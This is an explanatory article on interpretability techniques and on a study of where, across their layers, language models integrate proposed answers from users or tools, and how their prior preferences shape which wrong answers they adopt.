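# Where language models integrate external evidence: the layers involved, and why trust scores do not explain uptake

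## How a forward pass produces an answer, and how its layers are studied

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer with help. A calculator, a search engine, a user or another model supplies a piece of information, and the model has to do something with it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a sum. The question is 4 × 28 + 15, the correct answer is 127, and a calculator reports 137. The model can use the report, reject it, or work the sum out again. A quick check of the last digit doesn't help: 4 × 8 ends in 2, adding 5 makes 7, and 137 ends in 7 just as 127 does. (A report of 138 would fail that check.)

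Information like the calculator's report is *external evidence*. The answer it proposes, here 137, is the *candidate*, and a model *adopts* the candidate when it gives 137 as its final answer. The two main questions are where inside the network the evidence takes effect and what determines whether it takes effect at all. Kawada and Kellis argue that no single degree of trust in a source, such as a calculator, can explain what models adopt. To judge that argument, readers need some idea of how a model computes an answer and of the few techniques researchers have for examining that computation.

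### From text to an answer

A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each model does this in its own way. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). For the sum, we assume that 137 is a single token.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors up through a stack of *layers*. One trip from the bottom of the stack to the top is a *forward pass*. The layers do not replace a token's vector. They add to it, and researchers call the running total at each token position the *residual stream*. If h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, then

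h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + attention output + MLP output

so the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers have written so far, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Attention is the only component that moves information from one position to another, and it runs in one direction: a position can read from itself and from earlier positions, never from later ones.

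Suppose the prompt is "What is 4 × 28 + 15? A calculator reports 137. Answer:". The model predicts its answer from the vector at the final colon, the *answer position*. The token 137 is a few places earlier, at the *source position*. For the calculator's result to change the answer, attention must carry information from the source position to the answer position, either directly or through the tokens in between. The "where" question is about which layer or layers do this.

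After the last layer, an *unembedding* matrix converts the vector at the answer position into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A further step turns these scores into probabilities.

Researchers mostly work with the natural logarithms of these probabilities, in units called *nats*. Suppose that without the calculator's report the model gives 127 a probability of 0.60 and 137 a probability of 0.15. The *log-odds* of 137 against 127 are then ln(0.15/0.60), or −1.39 nats. If the report changes the probabilities to 0.20 for 127 and 0.70 for 137, the log-odds become ln(0.70/0.20), or +1.25 nats. The report has raised the log-odds by 2.64 nats, multiplying the odds by 14. (One nat multiplies them by about 2.7.) The *margin* is this same quantity, the log-probability of the candidate minus that of the correct answer. When an answer has several tokens, Kawada and Kellis add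 up the tokens' log-probabilities. The margin can change even when the printed answer does not. If a report raises the margin from −5 to −1, 127 is still more probable than 137, although the margin has moved by 4 nats.

### Knowledge in the weights, information in the prompt

During a forward pass, the model can draw only on its *weights*, the numbers fixed during training, and the text in the prompt. Models store a lot of factual knowledge in their weights, which researchers call *parametric memory*, so they can complete "The Colosseum is in" without a document. If the prompt includes a document that places the Colosseum in Paris, the document contradicts that memory. Researchers call this competition between external context and parametric memory a *knowledge conflict*.

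The sum differs slightly from the other cases because few models will have memorised that 4 × 28 + 15 is 127. They use their weights to compute it, more or less reliably. The conflict still has the same form, since the question alone favours one answer and the added text proposes another. But context and weights do not always favour different answers. Arithmetic slips are not random, and 137 may be exactly the mistake that the model tends to make unaided, in which case the weights partly favour the calculator's answer. Kawada and Kellis therefore measure how much probability a model gives the candidate before any report appears, and then track how the report changes it.

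### Reading a layer without touching it

The *logit lens*, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer, such as layer 10 or layer 20. Normally the model uses that matrix only on the top layer's vector. The lens produces a ranking of tokens as though the pass had stopped at the chosen layer, without changing the model's computation. At the answer position of the sum, the lens might rank 137 first at layer 20, with 127 well below it.

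Such a reading would mean that the vector at layer 20 contains something that the output layer would decode as 137. Later layers may still overwrite it, as Lincroft and colleagues note, and information that the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. Middle layers also need not store information in the form that the output layer uses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) reports that the logit lens works tolerably on GPT-2, where its readings converge fairly steadily on the final answer, but poorly on other models such as BLOOM. The paper's tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. A more recent variant, the J-lens, reads a vector by its average effect on later outputs.

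A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a layer's vectors, and it can detect distinctions that no single word expresses. For example, a researcher might run a model on many arithmetic problems, save the vectors at one layer, and label each by whether the reported value ends in the right digit. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the label from the vector, which leaves the forward pass unchanged. If the probe is highly accurate on new problems, the vectors encode the distinction in a form that a weighted sum of their numbers can extract.

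High accuracy may also mean that the probe is good at finding patterns in any data. Barez and colleagues recommend a control that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019, which is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. They add that even a probe that passes this test may have found information that an earlier layer produced and no later layer uses.

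### Changing a layer and watching the answer

*Activation patching* takes three runs. In the first, the calculator returns 117, which is as far from 127 as 137 is and also ends in 7, and the researcher saves the vectors. In the second, the calculator returns 137, and the researcher records the margin of 137 over 127. The third run repeats the second, except that the researcher replaces the vector at one layer and position with the saved vector from the first run, lets the layers above compute as usual, and records the margin again. The researcher repeats the third run for other layers and positions.

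Suppose that overwriting the source position at layer 5 cuts the margin by 3 nats, but overwriting it at layer 30 has no effect. Then the answer depends on what the source position holds at layer 5 but not on what it holds at layer 30, presumably because other positions have already read the value by then.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several ways to misread such results. Copying from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the copied state is sufficient for the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the original state was necessary. The two tests can give different results. If an output needs both component A and component B, breaking A alone destroys the output, but restoring A alone does not bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the output back, but breaking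 A alone has no effect. Some networks also contain backup components that take over when a researcher disables the usual one. In one case they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the measured effect understated the usual component's ordinary role. Patching also traces only what differs between the two prompts, so swapping 137 for 117 can locate the handling of the value but not of the word "calculator", which is the same in both.

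*Attention knockout* cuts a connection between two positions and needs no saved vectors. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, because any critical information has to pass between positions through attention. They set the raw attention score from one position to another to minus infinity, which gives the connection a weight of zero, across a window of neighbouring layers (nine of the 48 in their GPT-2 model, five of the 28 in GPT-J). For the sum, a researcher would stop the answer position from reading the 137 token in, say, layers 20 to 28. If the probability of 137 drops, the answer depended on information travelling along that connection in those layers. If the probability doesn't change, the answer may still depend on the 137 token, because the word "Answer" may have picked up the value in an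 earlier layer and passed it along.

*Steering* adds to a vector where patching replaces it. The researcher chooses a direction u of length one, for instance the direction that separates right last digits from wrong ones, and changes the vector at some layer to

h + λ‖h‖u

where λ sets the size of the push as a multiple of the vector's own length. The measurement is the margin as λ runs from negative to positive. If a push towards "wrong last digit" makes the model drop 137, the layers above respond to that direction. If no push at any layer moves the answer, then the model may well hold the distinction without acting on it, at least along the direction that the researcher tried.

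Researchers often combine these methods. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a user's mistaken opinion. They used the logit lens to track the right answer and the user's answer through the layers, then patched at the layers where the two conditions diverged.

### Present is not the same as used

The lens and the probe are observational methods. They can show that information is present in a layer, but however accurate they are, only an intervention can show that the model uses that information.

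*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) gives the clearest small example of a concept that can be read at a position where editing it rarely changes the answer. Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model from Google, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. The J-lens finds *Texas* at the word "Dallas" from layer 6 and at the last token from layer 23. A map of these readings would not distinguish the two positions. Zahedi and colleagues then replaced the Texas component of a vector with a California component. Across 40 such pairs of states, the swap produced the new state's capital 92% of the time at the city's position, but at most 8% of the time at the last position, whichever layer they edited.

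A failed edit is normally weak evidence, since the researcher may have edited in the wrong direction. Here, the edit at the last position did have an effect, as the model answered "California" to the Dallas question. The edit changed what the model was about to output but not the information it reasoned from. The test covers one model and 25 questions that the model already answered correctly, so it shows that information can be present without being used, but not how often this happens.

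Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for the same gap inside a single probe. Their probe reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model judges statements true or false. They broke the probe's direction into smaller features, removed some of them from the model's state, and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing features that the probe weighted heavily and that also affected the model's output flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that were important only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Some of the difference between the first two groups is due to selection, because the researchers chose the first group partly for its effect on the output. The 6% result is more informative because it shows that much of what the probe reads has little to do with the model's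 answer.

The opposite error is also possible. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision models that count objects in images. In the middle layers, changing the activations at the objects' positions affects the model's count, even though a probe reads the count poorly from them. In the final layers, a probe reads the count well from the same positions, but changing the activations there no longer affects the output.

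### When the intervention does the damage

A typical error with interventions is to damage the model and mistake the damage for a finding. A crude change to the residual stream can lower a model's confidence in every answer, which will shrink the margin of 137 over 127 whether or not the change had anything to do with calculators.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an intervention can create a state that the network would not naturally reach. If the natural states form a disc of radius r, a new state that combines the first coordinate of one point on the rim with the second coordinate of another can lie r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues found such departures in several common methods. Some are harmless because the later layers ignore the displacement. Others activate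 pathways that ordinary inputs never activate, and these can produce the output that the researcher predicted, but for the wrong reason. Copying a whole vector from a real run, as in the 117 example, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the neighbouring vectors were still computed from 137.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt could change the interpretation of a patching experiment.

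The usual protection is to compare the intervention with a matched random control, one that is equally large and disruptive but should not matter. For steering, the control is a push of the same size in a random direction. For feature removal, it is removing the same number of randomly chosen features. For knockout, it is cutting other connections in the same layers, as *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) does in windows of four layers. Tiwari and colleagues also check that the model still replies with "True" or "False" before interpreting a flipped answer.

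A steering direction can outperform a random control fairly easily, however. The vectors in Gemma-3-4B-it have 2,560 dimensions, and most random directions in such a space will change little that the later layers use. A steering direction that outperforms them has some effect, but showing that the effect matches the direction's label requires further tests, such as trying it on new items or comparing it with a direction for a related property.

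### Late in the network, late in the response

"Late in the network" means near the top of the stack of layers within one forward pass, while "late in the response" means after the model has generated many tokens. A model that writes out "4 × 28 is 112, and 112 + 15 is 127" makes a complete pass, from the bottom layer to the top, for every token. Because models have different numbers of layers, researchers compare them by *fractional depth*. Layer 24 is 75% of the way up the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but 67% of the way up the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B.

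A result that appears at a high layer cannot reach the lower layers in the same pass. To make it available there, the model has to write it out as a token and read that token on the next pass. If a report takes effect late in the network, few layers may therefore remain to process it before the model produces its next token. A model that writes at length gets many more passes in which to check it.

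An answer can appear late in the layers but early in the text, before the model writes any reasoning. Zahedi and colleagues asked for the capital of the country that contains the Sydney Opera House and told the model to think step by step. At the question mark, the J-lens ranked *Canberra* first from layer 25 of 34. Across the single-fact questions that the model got right, the lenses ranked the final answer first before any reasoning about 90% of the time. On puzzles about putting objects in order, they did so in 5 to 7% of cases and ranked a wrong answer first more often. Zahedi and colleagues made no edits in this experiment, so it remains unclear whether the early *Canberra* causes the model to write that answer later.

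## How a proposed answer shifts what the model was about to say

If a calculator returns 137 and two models then both give that answer, the report may have affected them very differently. A model that had given 137 a probability of 0.01 before the report has changed far more than one that had given it 0.60. Kawada and Kellis therefore measure each model's preference before it sees the report.

The study ran more than ten million trials on twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) from the Llama, Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 families. The problems cover arithmetic, school word problems, linear equations, logic formulas, physics, molecular sequences, quantum mechanics and genetics. Arithmetic gets the closest attention because the correct answer is always known and the difficulty is easy to control. The arithmetic experiments used all the models except the three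 Ministral ones.

### Three tasks for every problem

Each problem is used in three tasks. In the generation task, the model sees only the problem and answers it. In the checking task, it sees the problem with a proposed answer and judges whether that answer is right. In the use task, it answers the problem after seeing the same proposed answer, presented as a user's remark or a tool's output. The tasks are separate conversations, so the model can't see its verdict from the checking task during the use task.

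A typical use prompt for the sum from the last section, 4 × 28 + 15, includes the line "(For reference, my calculator showed 137.)". Kawada and Kellis write eight versions of this prompt, which vary in whether the user reports a calculator result or states a belief, whether this comes before or after the question, and whether the user adds a note of doubt. Three more versions present the number as the output of a tool.

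The standard instructions tell the model to reply with only the answer, and the researchers switch off any separate thinking phase. Most of the results below therefore describe answers the model gives without being able to write out the sum first.

The wrong candidates follow a fixed pattern around the correct answer. If the answer is 127, they include 137, 157 and 217, which keep the last digit, and 138, 156 and 216, which are about as far away but change it. They also include a near miss, 128, and a number borrowed from another problem. A model that rejects 138 more often than 137 is probably not reacting to distance, since the two are almost equally far from 127.

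### Measuring the preference first

To measure how likely a model is to answer 137 without a report, Kawada and Kellis append "Answer: 137" to the prompt with no report in it and add up the log-probabilities the model gives to the tokens of that line. This sum is the candidate's *prior support*. If a model split 137 into two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the number would have a probability of 0.15 and a log-probability of −1.90. The method works even for values the model would almost never print, which include most wrong candidates. Longer answers tend to get lower totals, so the researchers compare only candidates with the same number of tokens.

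They also identify the mistake each model tends to make on each arithmetic problem. They collect 48 unaided answers per problem, sampled with some randomness so that they can differ, and split them into two halves. The most common wrong answer in one half is the model's *characteristic error* for that problem (they call it the attractor). They use the other half to score how much support that error has.

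The split prevents selection bias. Suppose a model gives 137 and 117 equally often in the long run. In any 24 answers, one of them will probably lead by chance, and a researcher who picked the leader and then measured its frequency in the same 24 answers would overestimate it. Measuring it in the other 24 answers avoids this bias because they weren't used to pick the leader.

Each characteristic error has two to four control values. A control is about as far from the correct answer as the error is, has the same last-digit relation to the correct answer, and never appeared among the model's 48 answers. Because the error and its controls belong to the same problem, differences in difficulty between problems cannot explain any difference in how often the model adopts them.

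Kawada and Kellis also use this split to select problems by difficulty. They use one half of the answers to find problems that the model solves between 10% and 90% of the time, and the other half to estimate the success rate for the analysis. Few problems fall in that range for strong models. Only 55 of the first 6,000 did for Gemma-4-31B, so they added two more sets to reach at least 1,500 qualifying problems for every model. Their arithmetic results are therefore mostly about problems that the model solves unreliably, where outside help would also be most useful.

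### From the earlier margin to the final one

Let q(y) be the probability of an answer y before the evidence arrives and p(y) its probability afterwards. Call the proposed candidate v and the correct answer t. The margin of the candidate over the correct answer is log q(v)/q(t) before the evidence and log p(v)/p(t) after it. One can always write

log p(v)/p(t) = log q(v)/q(t) + shift

because the shift is simply the difference between the two margins. The equation becomes a theory only when someone says what the shift consists of.

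Kawada and Kellis assume that evidence does two things. It raises every earlier probability to a power, 1 + a, and it multiplies the candidate's share by an extra factor, e^φ. For every answer other than the candidate,

p(y) ∝ q(y)^(1+a)

and for the candidate itself,

p(v) ∝ q(v)^(1+a) × e^φ

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Dividing the second expression by the first, with t in place of y, removes the rescaling factor. Taking logarithms then gives

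log p(v)/p(t) = (1 + a) × log q(v)/q(t) + φ

or, in words, final margin = (1 + a) × earlier margin + evidence tilt. The *prior weight*, 1 + a, is how strongly the earlier preference still counts once the evidence is in. With a weight of 1 it counts in full, with a weight of 0.5 it counts half, and with a weight of 0 the model has discarded it. The *evidence tilt*, φ, is the push towards the candidate, measured in nats.

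Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, fixes the weight. A Bayesian *receiver* (the receiver is whichever model reads the evidence) multiplies each earlier probability by the probability of seeing that evidence if the answer were true:

p(y) ∝ q(y) × P(evidence | y)

Dividing and taking logarithms as before,

log p(v)/p(t) = log q(v)/q(t) + log [P(evidence | v) / P(evidence | t)]

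The earlier margin appears with a coefficient of exactly 1, so a = 0. The second term is the Bayesian tilt, which compares how probable the report would be if 137 were right with how probable it would be if 127 were right. Suppose a calculator is right 95% of the time, and when the answer is 127, one in ten of its errors is 137. The ratio is 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.1) = 190, so the tilt is ln 190 ≈ 5.2 nats. This calculation leaves out the receiver's own opinion of 137 because the earlier margin already includes it.

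### A worked example

The following numbers are also invented. Before any report, a model gives the correct answer, 127, a probability of 0.30, its characteristic error, 137, a probability of 0.60, and 138 a probability of 0.01. A report then adds a tilt of 3 nats to whichever value it proposes. Before the report, the margin of 138 over 127 is ln(0.01/0.30), or −3.40 nats. If the report proposes 138, a receiver with a prior weight of 0.5 ends up with a margin of 0.5 × (−3.40) + 3 = 1.30 nats, which is odds of about 3.7 to 1 in favor of 138 over 127. A Bayesian receiver ends up with −3.40 + 3 = −0.40 nats, or odds of about 0.67 to 1.

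| Candidate in the report | Odds against 127 before | After, prior weight 0.5 | After, prior weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 | 2 | 28 | 40 |
| 138 | 0.033 | 3.7 | 0.67 |

When the report proposes 137, both receivers rank it above the correct answer, 127. When the report proposes 138, only the discounting receiver ranks 138 above 127, because it gives half weight to its own evidence against 138. The Bayesian receiver's odds stay at 2 to 1 for 137 over 127, so it still gives the wrong answer, 137, as it would have without the report.

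Discounting therefore makes a model easier to persuade of answers it found implausible and slightly harder to persuade of answers it already preferred. In this example, a report has to supply 3.4 nats to lift 138 above 127 in the Bayesian receiver, but only 1.7 nats in the discounting receiver.

### How much the earlier preference counts

To measure the prior weight, Kawada and Kellis show a model several wrong candidates for the same problem, one at a time, and plot the final margin for each against its earlier margin. If the law holds and the tilt is about the same for all the candidates, the slope of the line is the prior weight.

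In the nine arithmetic models, the slope is between 0.20 and 0.65. The table lists it next to the share of trials in which each model adopted its own characteristic error and the matched controls.

| Model | Prior weight | Adopts own characteristic error | Adopts matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 94.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.50 | 99.2% | 66.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.64 | 99.3% | 62.6% |
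| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.30 | 93.9% | 55.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.51 | 65.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.20 | 98.5% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.22 | 99.0% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.34 | 95.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.38 | 97.1% | 66.3% |

For Llama-3.1-70B, a candidate that started 10 nats behind another ends up, on average, only about 5 nats behind. In arithmetic, the larger models within each family keep more of their earlier preference, but this pattern doesn't carry over to other subjects. On logic formulas, Llama-3.3-70B has a weight of only 0.17, compared with 0.41 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. All the weights are below 1, ranging from 0.13 to 0.69 across arithmetic, word problems, logic and physics, and they are close to zero on some quantum and genetics problems.

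A slope below 1 has at least two possible sources other than irrational updating. One is that a Bayesian receiver might expect users to make the same mistakes it makes. A report of 137 would then be weak evidence, because 137 is what a mistaken user would say, while a report of 138 would be harder to explain as a mistake. The tilt would be smaller for well-supported candidates, and the plotted line would have a slope below 1 even though a = 0. Kawada and Kellis treat the Bayesian tilt as constant within a problem, which is true only if the receiver expects errors to be spread evenly over the wrong answers. Their slopes are good evidence that earlier preferences carry over only in part, but weaker evidence for any particular explanation.

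The other source is noise in the support score, the quantity on the horizontal axis. Such noise flattens a fitted line, as Kawada and Kellis prove in their appendix. They acknowledge that the score is imperfect, and put its agreement with the support seen in the models' sampled answers at 0.38 to 0.58, where 1 would be perfect. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because all nine models have a lower weight when the number comes from a tool than when it comes from a user, and the support scores are the same in both cases.

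The weight can also vary for the same model. When a user supplies the number, the weight for Qwen3-32B is 0.44 in the main analysis but 0.14 in a separate analysis of 300 problems per model. I trust the range, and the fact that it lies below 1, more than the second decimal of any entry in the table.

### A model's own mistakes

The last two columns of the table show how readily each model adopts its own mistakes. Gemma-4-31B, the hardest of the nine to mislead, adopts about one matched control in fifteen but its own characteristic error about two times in three. Within problems, the difference between the two rates ranges from 0.062 in Qwen3-4B to 0.590 in Gemma-4-31B. Kawada and Kellis describe the effect as positive in all nine models, although they print no within-problem figure for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which accept almost anything and so leave little room for a difference. Their overall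 rates are also higher for their own errors than for the controls.

The characteristic error already had more support than the correct answer on most of these problems (77 to 96%, depending on the model), typically by 3 to 10 nats.

However, adoption also rises steadily with prior support among the controls, which the models never produced unaided, so characteristic errors are not a special category. A Bayesian receiver would show the same pattern, because its final margin also rises with its earlier margin. So the persuasiveness of familiar mistakes is not evidence of bad updating. If anything, a receiver that discounts its earlier preference should distinguish less sharply between familiar and unfamiliar mistakes than a Bayesian one.

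Support does not fully explain which answers the models adopt. Where there is room to measure it, characteristic errors get a larger boost than their support score predicts. Some of that may again be noise, since how often a model gives an answer can carry information that an imprecise score misses. Near misses such as 128 are a clearer exception. In seven of the nine models, they have more prior support on average than the matched controls, but the models adopt them less often. The tilt must therefore differ between candidates, possibly because 128 fails the last-digit check. The law does not specify how much such checks affect the answer.

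### Where the law is only approximate

The law assumes that a report of 137 directly affects only the model's support for 137. Apart from the general discounting, all other answers should keep their standing relative to one another. To test this, Kawada and Kellis showed each model one wrong value at a time on 300 problems and scored the other values as well.

Proposing an answer also shifts other answers. The proposed answer gains 7 to 36 nats, depending on the model and on whether a user or a tool supplies the number. A typical wrong alternative that nobody mentioned moves by 0.9 to 3.0 nats, and one in ten moves by at least 2.8 to 9.5 nats. In some models the correct answer also gains several nats. The proposed answer accounts for only 31 to 60% of the total movement.

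Kawada and Kellis consider the leak small enough to ignore when predicting whether a model adopts the candidate, because it is usually several times smaller than the main push. This is reasonable for the typical alternative but less convincing for the most affected tenth, whose leak reaches between 22 and 73% of the candidate's own tilt. A leak onto the correct answer matters little for the margin equation, which needs only the difference between the two pushes, but it matters more for predicting what a model will say when it neither adopts the candidate nor answers correctly.

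A language model accepts wrong candidates more readily on some problems than on others, even after accounting for each candidate's support. The statistical model represents this difference with a separate constant for each problem, called the *intercept*. The law also predicts, incorrectly, that the intercept will be lower when the language model's earlier answers are more spread out.

Because the prior is discounted, the model should adopt a new candidate less readily if it had spread its probability over many answers than if it was certain of one. A prior weight of 0.5 turns each earlier probability into its square root before rescaling. If the model was certain of one answer, the square roots add up to 1. If it spread its probability evenly over 100 answers, each 0.01 becomes 0.1 and the total is 10, so the new candidate is weighed against a total ten times as large.

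Kawada and Kellis measured the spread with a form of entropy, a standard measure of how uncertain a distribution is, and compared it with the intercepts. The law predicts coefficients between −0.36 and −0.80, but the measured coefficients are between +0.19 and +1.57, the opposite sign in all nine models. A model adopts a wrong candidate more readily when its earlier answers are more scattered.

Their explanation is that answers scatter most on problems the model is bad at, and that models accept more help on such problems for other reasons. This is plausible, because low competence goes with higher adoption elsewhere in the study. But the regression doesn't control for competence, so it can't show that the predicted effect would appear if competence were held constant. The law also predicts that the intercept falls as support for the correct answer rises. It does fall in all nine models,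 though in most of them by much less than predicted.

The law describes the relation between the candidate and the correct answer well. Within a problem, that relation is close to a straight line, and the probabilities behind it predict behaviour. The models print the candidate in 78 to 100% of trials when its final probability is above one half, and in 2 to 7% when it is below. The law is much less reliable as a description of the whole distribution of answers.

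### A Bayesian account of examples and steering

A different line of work makes good predictions with a model in which earlier preferences keep their full weight. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, study how a language model takes on a persona. They show it up to 128 example answers that fit a persona, such as a narcissist, then ask whether it would say a given statement. They also steer the language model towards the persona.

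Their starting point is Bayes' rule in the form

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

where the odds compare the persona with its absence. Examples in the prompt add to the likelihood ratio, and steering changes the prior odds. Since the two terms add up, a push from steering should reduce the number of examples that the model needs before it switches. The switch should also be abrupt. Moving the log-odds from −6 to −4 raises the probability of the persona from 0.2% to 1.8%, while moving them from −1 to +1 raises it from 27% to 73%.

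Both patterns appear in Llama-3.1-8B. The predictions have an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths that Bigelow and colleagues left out of the fit.

This success does not conflict with prior weights below 1. Kawada and Kellis compare many candidates whose earlier support they measured separately, so they can check how much of each difference remains. A persona experiment has only one starting preference per persona. If the model counted only half of that preference once examples arrived, its curve would look much like that of a model that started with a weaker preference and kept all of it, so we can hardly distinguish the two from a close fit.

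The persona model also departs from the simplest Bayesian picture, but in how it counts evidence. Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow as a power of the number of examples, N^(1−α). With α at 0.5, for illustration, 100 examples would count ten times as much as one, whereas 100 independent pieces of evidence would count 100 times as much.

### When the earlier estimate is written in the prompt

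Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, study the effect of including a model's previous judgment in its next prompt. They use records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At several points in each patient's stay, the model estimates the risk that the patient will need a ventilator within 24 hours. Most experiments use Qwen3-8B.

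In one experiment, researchers changed the earlier risk estimate in the prompt but kept the patient's current data the same. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by an average of 26.2 percentage points. The average rise was 24.5 points in a second group of patients, for whom the model predicted the need for drugs that support blood pressure. In about 30% of cases, though, the new estimate fell at some step as the earlier estimate rose.

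The "prior" in this experiment is a number in the text, which the model may or may not have produced itself. In Kawada and Kellis's terms, it is external evidence, not the prior support they measure. The 26 points show how strongly a stated estimate pulls the next one, but they cannot be converted into a prior weight.

Whether the model should use its earlier estimate depends on the data behind it. It should take the estimate into account if it can no longer see those data, but if it still has them, using the estimate would count the same evidence twice. The effect on accuracy is better evidence that something is wrong. When Zeng and Zhang gave the model its own real earlier estimates, its error grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%. Across eight models, the average error rose by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. However, the main model scored only 0.545 at ranking patients by risk to begin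 with, where guessing gives 0.5, so its earlier estimates contained little useful information.

Another experiment keeps the earlier estimate fixed and changes the patient's breathing data. Strong signs of worsening raise the estimate by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lower it by 26. Part of that gap could arise because an estimate that starts low has more room to rise than to fall. After Zeng and Zhang correct for the available room, the model responds slightly more to improvement when the changes are subtle, but still responds more to worsening when they are moderate or strong. How far evidence moves the estimate can therefore depend on its direction, even when the source and the earlier estimate are the same.

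## How the candidate's influence reaches the answer position

Kawada and Kellis overwrote vectors and blocked attention, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B, to trace how the calculator's 137 gets from the source position to the answer position. They conclude that the model integrates an outside answer late in the network, at the end of an ordered series of steps. Their measurements support late integration, with some qualifications, better than they support the order of the steps.

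### Overwriting the value layer by layer

The patching experiment uses 108 arithmetic problems, each with two prompts. The reported value is the model's characteristic error in one prompt, say 137, and a matched control in the other, say 117. Kawada and Kellis copied vectors from the 117 run into the 137 run, one layer and one position at a time, and recorded the margin each time.

Without copying, the mean margin is 9.95 nats with the characteristic error in the prompt, 2.09 with the control, and 2.99 with neither. If copying a vector removes everything specific to 137, the margin should fall to about 2.09, a drop of 7.86 nats. The table shows the margin after copying and, in brackets, the drop as a share of 7.86 nats.

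| Layer | Margin after overwriting the source position | Margin after overwriting the answer position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.16 to 2.37 (96–99%) | 9.97 (0%) |
| 23 | 4.76 (66%) | 9.07 (11%) |
| 26 | 8.26 (22%) | 6.78 (40%) |
| 31 | 9.65 (4%) | 3.36 (84%) |

The range in the first row holds for every layer up to 17. Through that layer, overwriting the single vector at the source position has almost the same effect as rewriting the prompt. After that, control of the margin gradually shifts from the source position to the answer position. The two curves cross at layer 25.25 of 32 (79% of the way up), which Kawada and Kellis call the *handoff*. In Qwen3-8B, the source position keeps full control through layer 28 and has lost it by layer 34, and the curves cross near layer 29 of 36 (81%).

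As a check, they also overwrote the positions before the reported value. This changed the margin by exactly 0.000 at every layer, as it should, because the two prompts are identical up to that point.

On average, the handoff happens gradually, over some 14 layers. At the crossing, overwriting either position alone removes only about a third of the effect (interpolated between the rows of the table). Some of the influence may be in the tokens between the two positions, or both positions may hold it, so that the effect persists when only one is overwritten. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this second possibility as the problem of backups. The averages also can't show whether the shift is gradual on every problem or abrupt at a different layer on each.

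In the last row, overwriting the answer position at layer 31 gives a margin of 3.36. If the model had nothing left to compute after that layer, the margin would be exactly 2.09, as in the control run. The difference presumably arises because later layers can still read 137 from earlier positions.

### Blocking attention to the value

On average, the characteristic error has a log-probability of −0.58 when the prompt includes a report of it and −2.90 when it doesn't. When Kawada and Kellis used attention knockout to stop every later position from attending to the reported value in layers 20 to 28, the log-probability fell by 1.43 nats to −2.01, which removed about 62% of the increase from the report. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens in the same layers lowered it by 0.005 nats.

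When no later position can read the value, blocking early layers has a larger effect than blocking layers 20 to 28. The order reverses when only the answer position loses access. Both results held on 120 new problems. In that replication, blocking the early layers for the answer position alone had no detectable effect on the log-probability (a change of −0.043 nats, with an interval from −0.163 to +0.079).

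The answer position therefore seems to take little directly from the value in the early layers. Other tokens do read from the value in those layers, and the answer position can later read from those tokens. "Late" describes only the last step, when the vector at the answer position changes.

Blocking only the direct path from an input to the answer position can leave much of the input's influence intact. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) stopped the answer position of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text, from attending to the user's question in any of its 36 layers. When the question came just before the answer, accuracy fell by only 5.6 percentage points. They point out that the tokens between the question and the answer had already attended to the question, so its content could still reach the answer position indirectly.

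It is less clear what the early layers pass on. Kawada and Kellis suggest that early attention distributes the value to many later positions, but the patching results do not fit this easily. If usable copies of 137 had spread by layer 17, overwriting the source position at that layer would have left them intact, and the margin should have stayed well above the control level. Instead, the margin fell to within 0.3 nats of that level. Either the copies carry very little, or later reading from the source position overrides them.

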